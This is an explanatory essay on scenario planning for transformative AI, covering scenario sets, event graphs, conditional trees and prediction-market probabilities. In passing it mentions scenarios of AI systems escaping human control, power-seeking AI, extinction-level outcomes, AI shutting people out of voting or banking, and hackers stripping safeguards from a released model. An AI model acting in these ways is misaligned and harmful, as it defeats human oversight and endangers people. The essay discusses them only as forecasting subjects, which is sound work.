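# Scenario planning for transformative AI with crowd-sourced event maps and prediction-market probabilities

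## What scenario planning and prediction markets are

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when the future is too uncertain to predict. Planners describe several courses that events could take, work out what each would mean for them, and test their plans against all of them. A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Traders set the price, which observers read as an estimate of the event's probability. Some people who plan for advanced AI combine the two by writing a set of possible futures, breaking those futures into events, and using markets to estimate the probability of each event.

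The method combines forecasts and scenarios, which people easily confuse. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, given as a probability, a date or a range. A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, whether or not anyone thinks it the most likely, and helps people work out what that world would look like and what to do in it. For example, a forecaster might give a 60 percent probability to the event "AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2028". A scenario writer would suppose that it happens and ask who controls those systems, how rival companies respond, and what a regulator would by then wish to have done two years earlier. Anyone can score the forecast after 2028, but the scenario is harder to mark right or wrong because a future that never arrived may still have been worth preparing for.

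### From RAND to Shell

Most histories of scenario planning begin with Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. SRI, an institute that helped to formalise the technique, gives the same account in its short note *Scenario planning*. Sources disagree about the date. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says the technique began in the 1950s and names the French government and the US military alongside RAND. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) says it began at RAND in the 1960s. Both agree that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the 1970s.

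The economist Pierre Wack, one of the two men who led the Shell work, gives the fullest account of it. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) begins by arguing that forecasts are dangerous because they are right more often than not. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the turning points, when a company most needs the warning. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median of five prominent forecasts was that US output would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but output fell by 1.8 percent.

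Shell's early scenarios were not much better as a guide. In 1970 the French subsidiary combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the French oil regime (liberalised or unchanged), into four scenarios. Each pointed to a different strategy, and managers had no basis for choosing among them. The planners did learn from the exercise to separate the uncertain from what Wack calls the "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can know that high water will reach them within days.

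Shell's planners then looked for the equivalent of that rainfall in the oil market. They examined each producing country and concluded that none had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the revenue. The countries with the most oil therefore had good reason to leave some of it in the ground, while demand from the United States, Europe and Japan kept climbing. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios. The first involved a supply disruption. They included the second, in which the world somehow found enough oil, mainly to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before.

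The "three miracles" scenario, one of the second family, required great luck in exploration, producers willing to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no wars or accidents at a time when the industry had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30 percent chance of finding the necessary reserves in each individual oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces. With just three provinces, and if the finds were independent, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent.

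The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Shell's planners had tentatively expected it in 1975, so the usual claim is that management was ready for the oil crisis but not for its timing. Even that claim needs some discounting, because Wack was describing his own programme twelve years later, and by his own count no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations. He concluded that a scenario succeeds when it changes how managers see the world, and that a good document is not enough. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article similarly describes the Shell tradition as one that "has never really been about predicting the future".

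Other organisations adapted the method so freely that Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat another researcher's verdict of "methodological chaos". Planners still disagree about whether scenarios should carry probabilities, among other things. The different versions share only a basic approach. In Chermack and colleagues' description of current practice, planners write a small set of contrasting scenarios, each describing a plausible future state and its likely effects on the organisation.

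### Why AI planners took it up

Wack noticed that the Shell managers who found the early scenarios useless were used to dealing with uncertainty. They routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on an exploration well. But in drilling they had theories to apply, similar rock formations to compare, and familiar ways to spread the risk, and they had none of these for judging the future of the whole oil market.

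People planning for advanced AI lack much of the evidence that forecasters usually rely on. A forecaster normally starts from a base rate, the frequency with which something happened in comparable past cases. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, points out that no base rate exists for the largest questions, such as whether humanity will survive the arrival of transformative AI. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Forecasters also have few settled AI questions against which to check their accuracy. The stakes are high enough that waiting for agreement is risky too, which is why the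 report compares AI planning to the contingency planning that defence ministries do for wars they think unlikely.

Scenarios offer a way to work under those conditions. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveys the available tools, including novels, expert surveys, workshops and role-play, and judges that none of them can reliably predict the future of AI. He thinks they are still useful because they widen the range of futures that people consider, so that fewer developments surprise them, and because they give people a shared language for arguing about which futures to aim for.

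Convergence Analysis illustrates scenario planning with three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek. They differ only in when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, arrives: in about five years, in about twenty, or not within the period at all, so that business goes on as usual. A training programme for workers might be sensible in the twenty-year scenario but far too slow in the five-year one. According to Convergence Analysis, a strategy would ideally work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. That judgement requires estimates of probability, which scenario planning alone does not provide.

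### What counts as transformative AI

Any probability for "transformative AI" depends on how the term is defined. The usual definition, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2016 at the funder Open Philanthropy, is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that modellers often replace this with something easier to measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Karnofsky's definition concerns effects on society, whereas AGI usually refers to what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

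The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when two milestones would have even odds of being reached. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The answers were also unstable, since a similar survey only a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164.

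Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap in two ways that are hard to reconcile. At one point they treat it as a real difference, because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as laboratories to build them. Elsewhere they list it as a framing effect, meaning that the answers change with the wording of the question. Adoption alone seems too weak an explanation, so some of the gap probably comes from the wording. In the report's own historical comparison, the electrification of American factories, productivity gains trailed the first adoption by two to four decades, and a machine that beat people at every task should be easier to put to work than an electric motor was.

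Even carefully worded forecasts can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (perhaps only inside one company), when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could therefore both be right. A planner who applies one forecaster's probability to the other's scenario makes an error that later calculation cannot correct.

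### One contract

A prediction market requires people to settle how an event is worded, because money changes hands based on that wording. Suppose an exchange lists a contract, trading at 30 cents, that pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. The resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether the contract pays, define what counts as the event and who checks.

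A trader who believes the event has a 40 percent chance will want to buy the contract at 30 cents. She sees a 40 percent chance of gaining 70 cents (the $1 payout minus the price) and a 60 percent chance of losing her 30 cents. Her expected gain is 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = 10 cents per contract, which equals her probability in percent minus the price in cents (40 − 30). A trader who believes the chance is 20 percent can buy the opposite contract, which costs about 70 cents and pays $1 if the event does *not* happen. He thinks it will pay 80 percent of the time, so he also expects to gain about 10 cents.

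Anyone with money who thinks a price is wrong has a reason to trade. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so each trade moves it towards the trader's own belief. The case for reading 30 cents as "about 30 percent" rests on this mechanism. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on the blog Astral Codex Ten goes as far as advising readers who can't tell which of several competing experts to trust to always trust a prediction market instead. The argument assumes that traders are well informed, well funded and free to act. Where fees, small stakes or long waits limit their trading, the price can settle some distance from any sensible probability.

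### Four platforms

Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus all publish numbers that people quote as the odds of AI events, but they produce those numbers in different ways.

Polymarket users trade shares with one another at prices between $0 and $1, using a digital token backed by dollars. Each dollar put up creates one "Yes" share and one "No" share. After the event, the winning share pays $1 and the losing share pays nothing, so the two prices add up to roughly a dollar. The probability displayed on the site is normally the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. In Polymarket's example, buyers bid 34 cents and sellers ask 40, so the site displays 37 percent, although nobody has yet agreed to trade at 37 cents. Kalshi is also a real-money market where users buy shares in outcomes.

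Manifold is a prediction market where users bet mana, a play currency they cannot convert to cash, and compete for prestige. Users also write the questions, so the topics range very widely and include many AI questions too obscure or too distant to attract real money. However, the penalty for being wrong is weaker than in a real-money market.

Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market, although Sarma and colleagues count it among the prediction markets. Its forecasters enter probabilities without buying or staking anything, as the site's staff stress in *Less Noise, More Truth*. The site scores each forecaster under a rule meant to reward honest estimates, ranks them on yearly leaderboards, and awards medals or cash prizes in tournaments. Outsiders quote the Community Prediction, a time-weighted summary of everyone's forecasts. A user who thinks the community is badly wrong can enter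 a better number but cannot profit by trading against the worse ones, so a single well-informed person has less power to move the result than a well-funded trader would in a market. But no one has to lock up money for ten years to answer a question about 2036.

### The procedure from start to finish

To build a weighted set of scenarios, a planner first chooses the scenarios and defines what would count as each one having happened. The planner then breaks them into events that an outsider could check and arranges these in an event graph, a map whose nodes are possible events and whose arrows show which events change the chances of which others. Many people can contribute to the map. For each event, the planner finds or opens a prediction market and converts its price into a probability. The planner then uses these probabilities and the arrows to calculate each scenario's weight, which is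 the probability assigned to that scenario. The weights can sum to 1 only if the scenarios exclude one another and cover every case. As dates pass, the planner compares the probabilities with what happened and corrects the map. Finally, someone has to decide what to do now, while several of the scenarios are still possible.

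## Choosing a set of AI scenarios

A poor choice of scenarios can make their probabilities meaningless, however good the estimates are. People have built sets of AI scenarios in six main ways. Most wanted to widen readers' thinking and never meant to attach probabilities, so anyone who adds them later has to check what kind of set they have.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest method, used by Shell's French planners in 1970, crosses the two extremes of one uncertain factor with those of another to get four scenarios. Convergence Analysis does this for AI on a slightly larger scale, crossing Korinek's three scenarios for the arrival of AGI with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty for making AI safe (optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic). This gives nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time.

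Scenarios should combine the factors because their effects can interact. Considered alone, AGI in twenty years looks better than AGI in five, but if safety is easy, five may be better because the benefits arrive sooner. Convergence Analysis notes that Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law could not examine such interactions. Its five factors produced 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, so they assessed the law against each factor separately.

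A small grid leaves out everything that isn't on its axes. In the nine-scenario example, a world where one company controls the best systems falls in the same cell as a world where fifty companies do. Planners can add factors, but Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason directly about no more than four to six.

### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis builds candidate scenarios from several parameters at once. The planner lists the parameters that matter, such as the date of transformative AI, the takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). The planner then gives each parameter a few possible values, and every combination of one value per parameter is a candidate scenario. With five values per parameter, two parameters give 25 candidates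 and ten give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625.

The planner then removes the candidate combinations that contradict themselves. Most contradictions are between two values, so the planner can check pairs of values instead of reading all ten million candidates. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 possible pairs of values, which makes 1,125 checks. For instance, "transformative AI never arrives" contradicts "takeoff lasts a few months". Ruling out that one pair of values removes every candidate that contains it, which is 5⁸ = 390,625 candidates, or 4 percent of the total.

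Even so, far too many combinations usually remain. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used expert ratings to reduce them. They defined 14 parameters with three or four values each, for 15,116,544 combinations. (They report 47 values in total, but the factors they multiplied add up to 46.) Respondents rated each value separately, returning 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. The researchers then paired up the values, removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, and gave each of the remaining 1,120 pairs the average of its two ratings. Finally, they sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, using a standard clustering algorithm that lets the user choose the number of groups.

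Kilian and colleagues turned each group into a scenario. In "Balancing Act", the mildest, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than forty years to arrive. In "Accelerating Change", technology giants displace governments as the dominant powers. "Shadow Intelligent Networks" describes many limited AI agents that together become hard to control. In "Emergence", which respondents thought least likely and most dangerous, a non-Western state makes a sudden leap in capability within twenty years, during an arms race.

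The ratings behind these futures look like probabilities but don't follow the rules of probability. Respondents gave AGI-level capability a likelihood of 0.51 and a "competitive" takeoff 0.55, so the pair received the average, 0.53. The probability that both happen can't be higher than 0.51, and if the two were independent it would be about 0.28. The ratings for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in more than 40 years were 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51 even though at most one of the three can be right. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to treat the survey as a ranking exercise and not as prediction, so the scores are only misleading if someone later reads them as probabilities.

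The clustering method also has a weakness, since two values can have similar scores without tending to occur together. Kilian conceded in the discussion under *AI Alternative Futures*, the call for participants, that the survey was "rather ambiguous". As Convergence Analysis points out, the four futures cannot be better predictions than the expert opinions they are based on.

### Storylines for policymakers

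The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started from the same technique but produced stories. Its team listed 25 parameters, kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. One question is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

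Of the 512 scenarios, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not see enough at stake. This rule alone removes a quarter of the scenarios. Some of the other rules are more debatable. Unless there was a multilateral agreement, the team did not allow a clear front-runner (a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else) together with an American lead over China of less than a year. But a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both definitions as the team worded them. The team also dropped scenarios in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It thought these were plausible but less relevant to policy.

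The team grouped what was left into about ten storylines, wrote them out year by year, and revised them with comments from 20 experts, none directly affiliated with the industry. The published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI progress slows until a leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, the run disappoints and investment collapses, but people keep cheap and useful tools. In the second, the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model to the public, and hackers exploit that model once others have broken its safeguards.

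Branching shows policymakers roughly when the futures separate, and so how long they have to act. The team considered assigning probabilities to the storylines and decided not to. A reader would struggle to add them afterwards, because ten probabilities that sum to 1 would leave nothing for the plausible futures that the team dropped.

### One story written forward from the present

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a single detailed story, *AI 2027* (2025). The group wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and repeated the process. The group lists trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback among its inputs. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from over 100 people. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts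 storms ahead* (2025), the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn them into a narrative.

The result is a month-by-month account that readers can check as the dates pass. It has two endings. The group reached the first by asking at each step what would happen next, and added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so the two are not equally serious forecasts.

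A detailed story is good for testing policies. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* tests a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for harm. The law might prevent some risky public releases early in the story, but it does nothing later if the people who would enforce it are no longer around. A vague scenario would probably have hidden that problem. However, a single story covers only one path, and a policy that works there may fail on the thousands that branch off earlier.

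### Forecasting questions and automated search

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, connected its AI Pathways scenarios to forecasts. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and wrote two reports. The first describes a "Tool AI" future, in which people build powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. The second describes "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which progress comes from many independent groups and favours defensive technologies. Metaculus then opened questions on milestones from both futures, with a $5,000 prize for the best comments.

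This gives planners numbers that forecasters can update, which the storylines lack. But the numbers apply to milestones, and a milestone can occur in many futures besides the one that inspired it. The two futures can also overlap, since decentralised groups could build tool-like systems. Neither covers a race to AGI, which the institute deliberately left out because other scenarios already focus on it. A project member told a reader that most people they spoke to saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement, with AGI still possible later. The world could therefore match the Tool AI scenario in 2030 and an AGI scenario in 2040.

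The newest method uses a computer program to search for scenarios. In *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), an analyst describes the present situation, the actors and their goals, and the actions open to each actor, including what each action requires and changes. The analyst also picks the "drivers", the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another, and limits the number of events. The program then searches the chains of events within that limit and returns one storyline for each different set of final values it can reach. It doesn't rank the storylines by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures.

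The researchers tried Polyscene on wars and shipping disruptions, but have not applied it to AI. In the war example, six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, Polyscene found eight reachable outcomes involving wars between five different pairs. Three of those pairs fought within five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. However, the researchers built the model in 2026, when they knew about the wars, and they present the result as an illustration, not a standalone test.

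Polyscene also shows that a set of scenarios can be incomplete even if none of them overlap. Each of its eight outcomes is a different exact combination of wars, but the program deliberately excludes the outcome people already expect, in this case no war, because its designers want scenarios to challenge readers. It also misses outcomes that need a longer chain of events. For two days in June 2025, all three wars were under way at once, a combination that appears in none of the eight outcomes.

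### When a set can carry weights

Scenarios should exclude one another and cover every case, and weights that sum to 1 don't prove that they do. Suppose a planner gives 40 percent to "AGI arrives by 2030", 40 percent to "AI causes mass unemployment" and 20 percent to "little changes". The first two events could both happen. If there is a 30 percent chance that they do, the chance of at least one is 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 percent, but the planner has treated it as 80 percent. The set also omits a world in which AGI arrives in 2035 and everyone keeps their job.

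A complete morphological list passes this test if each parameter's values cover every possibility without overlapping. Impossible combinations can be removed safely because their probability is zero, but removing unlikely or uninteresting ones leaves some probability unaccounted for. The usual fix is to add a category for everything else. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, for instance, 75 researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided their probability among five explanations and "other". Planners can't prepare for "other", so if it receives a large share, they probably need to look for a missing scenario.

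The best-known classification of AI futures shows how hard the test is to pass. *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, names five possibilities. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, arranges them as a tree. The first branch separates AI-Fizzle, in which AI has no huge impact, from the other four. The next separates worlds in which civilisation recognisably continues from those in which it doesn't. If it continues, the good outcome is Futurama and the bad one is AI-Dystopia. If it doesn't, autonomous AIs act as "benevolent gods" in Singularia, and AI causes human extinction or something similar in Paperclipalypse.

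A tree like this can't put every future in exactly one place, because some of its questions don't have definite answers. For example, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* defines Futurama by "great advances" and AI-Dystopia by "great harm". If by 2050 AI has cured most cancers and has also given governments a permanent record of what every citizen says, the world will have seen both.

Other futures fall between the worlds. For example, AIs might run everything and ignore a surviving but powerless human population, in which case they would not be benevolent gods but humanity would not be extinct either. The boundary of AI-Fizzle is also unclear. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines it as a future in which AI has less effect than "the industrial revolution or the computer revolution", which doesn't settle whether a future where AI matters more than computers but less than industrialisation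 would count.

Humanity could also move from one world to another, as Aaronson and Barak acknowledge. It might enjoy Futurama for decades and then die out. Forecasting questions about the five worlds therefore need a date, and the dates chosen vary widely. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) uses 2050, while Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* uses 2150. If the future fits none of the worlds, the first Manifold market resolves to the closest one. This rule ensures that the market can resolve, but it means traders are partly betting on what the judge will consider close.

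Aaronson and Barak concentrated on extreme cases, did not try to be exhaustive and assigned no probabilities, so none of this counts against their essay. Someone who wants to assign probabilities to the worlds has to fix a date, replace words like "great" with thresholds, and ask the questions in a set order so that the first "yes" determines the scenario. For example, the first question might be whether AI has killed more than half of humanity by the end of 2050. If so, the outcome would count as a catastrophe even if AI had cured many diseases beforehand.

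### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Even with a sound set, people tend to give too much weight to the best-described scenarios. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the underlying error, known as the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85 percent of the students chose it.

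Even experienced forecasters can assign a higher probability to a detailed scenario than to one part of it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

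Readers can easily make the same mistake with AI scenarios, because a good scenario explains how each event leads to the next. Suppose a story has 20 steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones did. Every step will seem reasonable, but the chance of the whole story is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Good writing probably makes the problem worse, because it can make events feel likelier without changing their probability. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, while the events remained the group's best guess.

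The AI Futures Project would reply that it never expected every detail to come true, and it says it hopes only that the story will "rhyme with reality". That is a reasonable defence, but the probability would then apply to a broad class of similar futures, such as "an AI company automates most of its research before 2029 and then loses control of its systems". A planner can estimate the probability of that class and use the month-by-month story to work out what living through such a future might be like.

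## Maps of future events built by many contributors

In an event graph, each node is an event that will either happen or not, and an arrow from one node to another means that learning whether the first event happened would change the probability of the second. Suppose a planner thinks a binding treaty on AI has a 30 percent chance if a serious AI accident happens first and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. The arrow from "accident" to "treaty" represents the difference between those two probabilities, and the planner could delete the arrow if they were equal.

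An arrow from one event to another doesn't have to mean that the first causes the second. An accident might make a later catastrophe seem more likely because it reveals that AI systems are dangerous, but also less likely because it frightens governments into acting. The arrow shows only the net effect, so two people can draw the same arrow and disagree about whether the accident raises or lowers the risk.

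If every node has probabilities like these, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a Bayesian network. Software can then calculate the probability of any event in the network. Projects that build such maps differ mainly in who chooses the events, who draws the arrows and who supplies the probabilities.

### One person's map, each visitor's numbers

Map of AI Futures is an interactive flowchart. Its author chose the questions and arrows, and visitors set only the probabilities. At each question, a visitor uses a slider to set the probability of each answer, assuming events have already reached that point. The site then shows the chance of reaching every node, with totals for good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes.

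The author had planned to combine visitors' estimates into a group forecast but ran out of time, so the site produces private forecasts that nobody scores. One early user's results suggest how much the map's fixed structure affects these forecasts. The sliders produced an 8.9 percent chance of extinction, a 1.1 percent chance of a good outcome and a 90 percent chance of something in between. The user's direct estimates were 10 percent for extinction, 88 percent for utopia and 2 percent for something in between. The extinction figures nearly agree, but those for a good future differ by a factor of 80. The user suspected that the map lacked a few key paths, though the direct estimates may also have been careless. A visitor who wants to add a missing path has to copy the code and build a new map.

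The *Singularity Possibilities Map* uses about 20 questions on AI capability, alignment, governance and power to match each visitor to one of 28 scenarios, with a timeline and short scenes written for the visitor's profession. This makes the consequences of a set of beliefs vivid. However, visitors give answers rather than probabilities, so someone who is 60 percent sure of an answer follows the same path as someone who is certain, and the site can't show how likely the final scenario is.

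### Maps built by groups of experts

Experts in a workshop can also choose the events and arrows, if they can agree on them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recount that 13 researchers met in 2009 to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. The researchers tended to favour routes that matched their own work. They loosely arranged seven milestones, from learning to play video games to doing ordinary human jobs, but did not agree on a path between them.

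Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed another attempt using scenario network mapping, in which about 20 people spend several days writing 30 to 50 small scenarios and linking them by cause and effect. Many routes can appear on the same map, so the group doesn't have to choose one. Because this technique produces no probabilities, Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, proposed judgmental distillation mapping, which condenses expert judgement into a map of 6 to 30 scenarios with probabilities attached. He lists its expense and its need for a diverse group of experts as weaknesses. He compares mapping techniques by size, strengths and weaknesses but not by accuracy, so his comparison gives no reason to trust one technique's probabilities more than another's.

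A research team drew the map for the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR). The team started from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk and expanded it by reviewing the literature and consulting experts. Many of the map's nodes are hypotheses, such as whether advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes the map and an early software version that can take probability estimates. Experts were to supply these, and any user could replace them. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team was still asking readers how to collect the estimates. MTAIR is therefore more useful for locating disagreements than for forecasting, and since its final nodes are catastrophes, nobody can check its accuracy against past cases.

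Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to speed up this work with language models. His system turns a written argument into a hierarchy of claims, then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network. Meyer tested it on arguments including Joe Carlsmith's case that AI systems may seek power, and reports that it reduced weeks of work to minutes. With this method, a person can contribute to a map just by having published an argument. But if the model extracts the argument incorrectly, the map will misrepresent the author's beliefs. Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

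### Choosing events by how much they would change a forecast

A map has room for only some of the events people suggest, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a way to choose among them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Each interviewee first estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, which the researchers defined as a population below 5,000. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that would change this estimate, and said what it would become if each event happened. The result was a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which every branch ends at the same question.

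FRI staff rewrote the suggestions as 75 forecasting questions and had other forecasters score them by "value of information". The score depends on how much an event would change a person's forecast and on how likely the person thinks the event is. If U is the final outcome and C is the candidate event, the score is

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a revised probability q is from the original p. Dividing the score by the highest possible one, which belongs to a question that would settle U completely, gives the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

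Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. An event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will rise to 30 percent, and if it doesn't happen, her estimate will fall to 5 percent. That event scores about 14 percent. An event that would raise her estimate to 90 percent but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance scores about 0.5 percent.

Eight superforecasters scored 13 of the interview questions and ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The highest-scoring interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively, received 6.34 percent, while the highest-scoring popular question received 0.28 percent. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times higher on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

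The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters helped select most of the 13 from the original 75, whereas the researchers picked the popular questions mainly by their number of users. A few strong opinions also had a large effect on the scores. For example, the second-best question, about AI systems shutting many people out of voting, banking or housing, owed much of its score to one enthusiastic respondent. Most importantly, the score measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can check before 2030 whether those changes would be justified.

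The experts' answers also show that an arrow can be hard to interpret. They thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems shut people out in this way than if they did not. A reader of FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why such a warning wouldn't lead society to act and so reduce the risk. One of the researchers replied that only four to six experts had judged each event. In a separate FRI study, an overlapping group had expected that warnings involving deaths or major damage would *lower* the risk. FRI has since put its extinction question and four of the indicator events to a larger crowd in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its events have also appeared on Manifold.

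### Traders who edit a shared network

To put the four best events on one map, FRI asked its superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no. The same method would have required 1,024 judgements for ten events. A Bayesian network needs far fewer because each event depends directly only on the events with arrows pointing to it. If no event has more than two incoming arrows, each event needs at most four probabilities, so ten events need at most 40.

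DAGGRE and SciCast, two markets run from George Mason University, let traders set those probabilities. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, supported the work. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues call their system a "combinatorial prediction market", meaning that traders can bet on combinations of events as well as on single ones. If a trader thinks that a new type of battery would make electric airliners more likely, she can raise the probability of the airliner *given* the battery from 20 to 35 percent without changing the probability of the battery. She gains if both arrive and loses if the battery arrives without the airliner. If the battery never arrives, she neither gains nor loses. Everyone edits the same network, so the software recalculates everything that depends on the airliner, and the next trader starts from the new numbers.

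This arrangement keeps the crowd's probabilities consistent with one another, which separate markets do not. But traders can only bet on connections in the network, so leaving out an arrow between two events means assuming they have no direct connection.

It is harder to say how much the network improved forecasts. DAGGRE and SciCast came out of an IARPA forecasting contest that ran from 2010 to 2015. A reader who wanted each team's Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) called the details "oddly elusive" in *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*. Even a good overall score would not show that the network helped, because markets without links between events can also be accurate. A useful test would compare the same traders' forecasts of the same events with and without the links.

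### The "okay outcome" markets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to go badly, set up a Manifold market on why it might turn out okay, titled *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. The market lists 15 reasons, labelled A to O, and a catch-all. An outcome counts as okay if people now alive escape death and other awful fates, and if the future achieves at least 20 percent of the best attainable value. Drawn as an event graph, the market would have an arrow from each reason to the okay outcome and no arrows between reasons.

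The reasons overlap. Humanity might delay AI long enough to solve alignment (option B) and use AI systems to do much of the research (option M). In option O, early AI makes civilisation saner and better coordinated, and Yudkowsky notes that this doesn't exclude all the other options. If several reasons turn out to be true, somebody will have to pick the main one.

Yudkowsky also warned readers about the unpacking effect, in which people give a category more total probability when it is split into many parts and the alternative is not. He had listed 15 ways for things to go well but had not listed the ways they could go badly, so readers might conclude that good outcomes were likely. As he put it, reality "need not actually allocate more total probability" to the good outcomes. He also described the opposite trick, in which splitting an outcome into a long series of supposedly necessary steps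 can make it look almost impossible.

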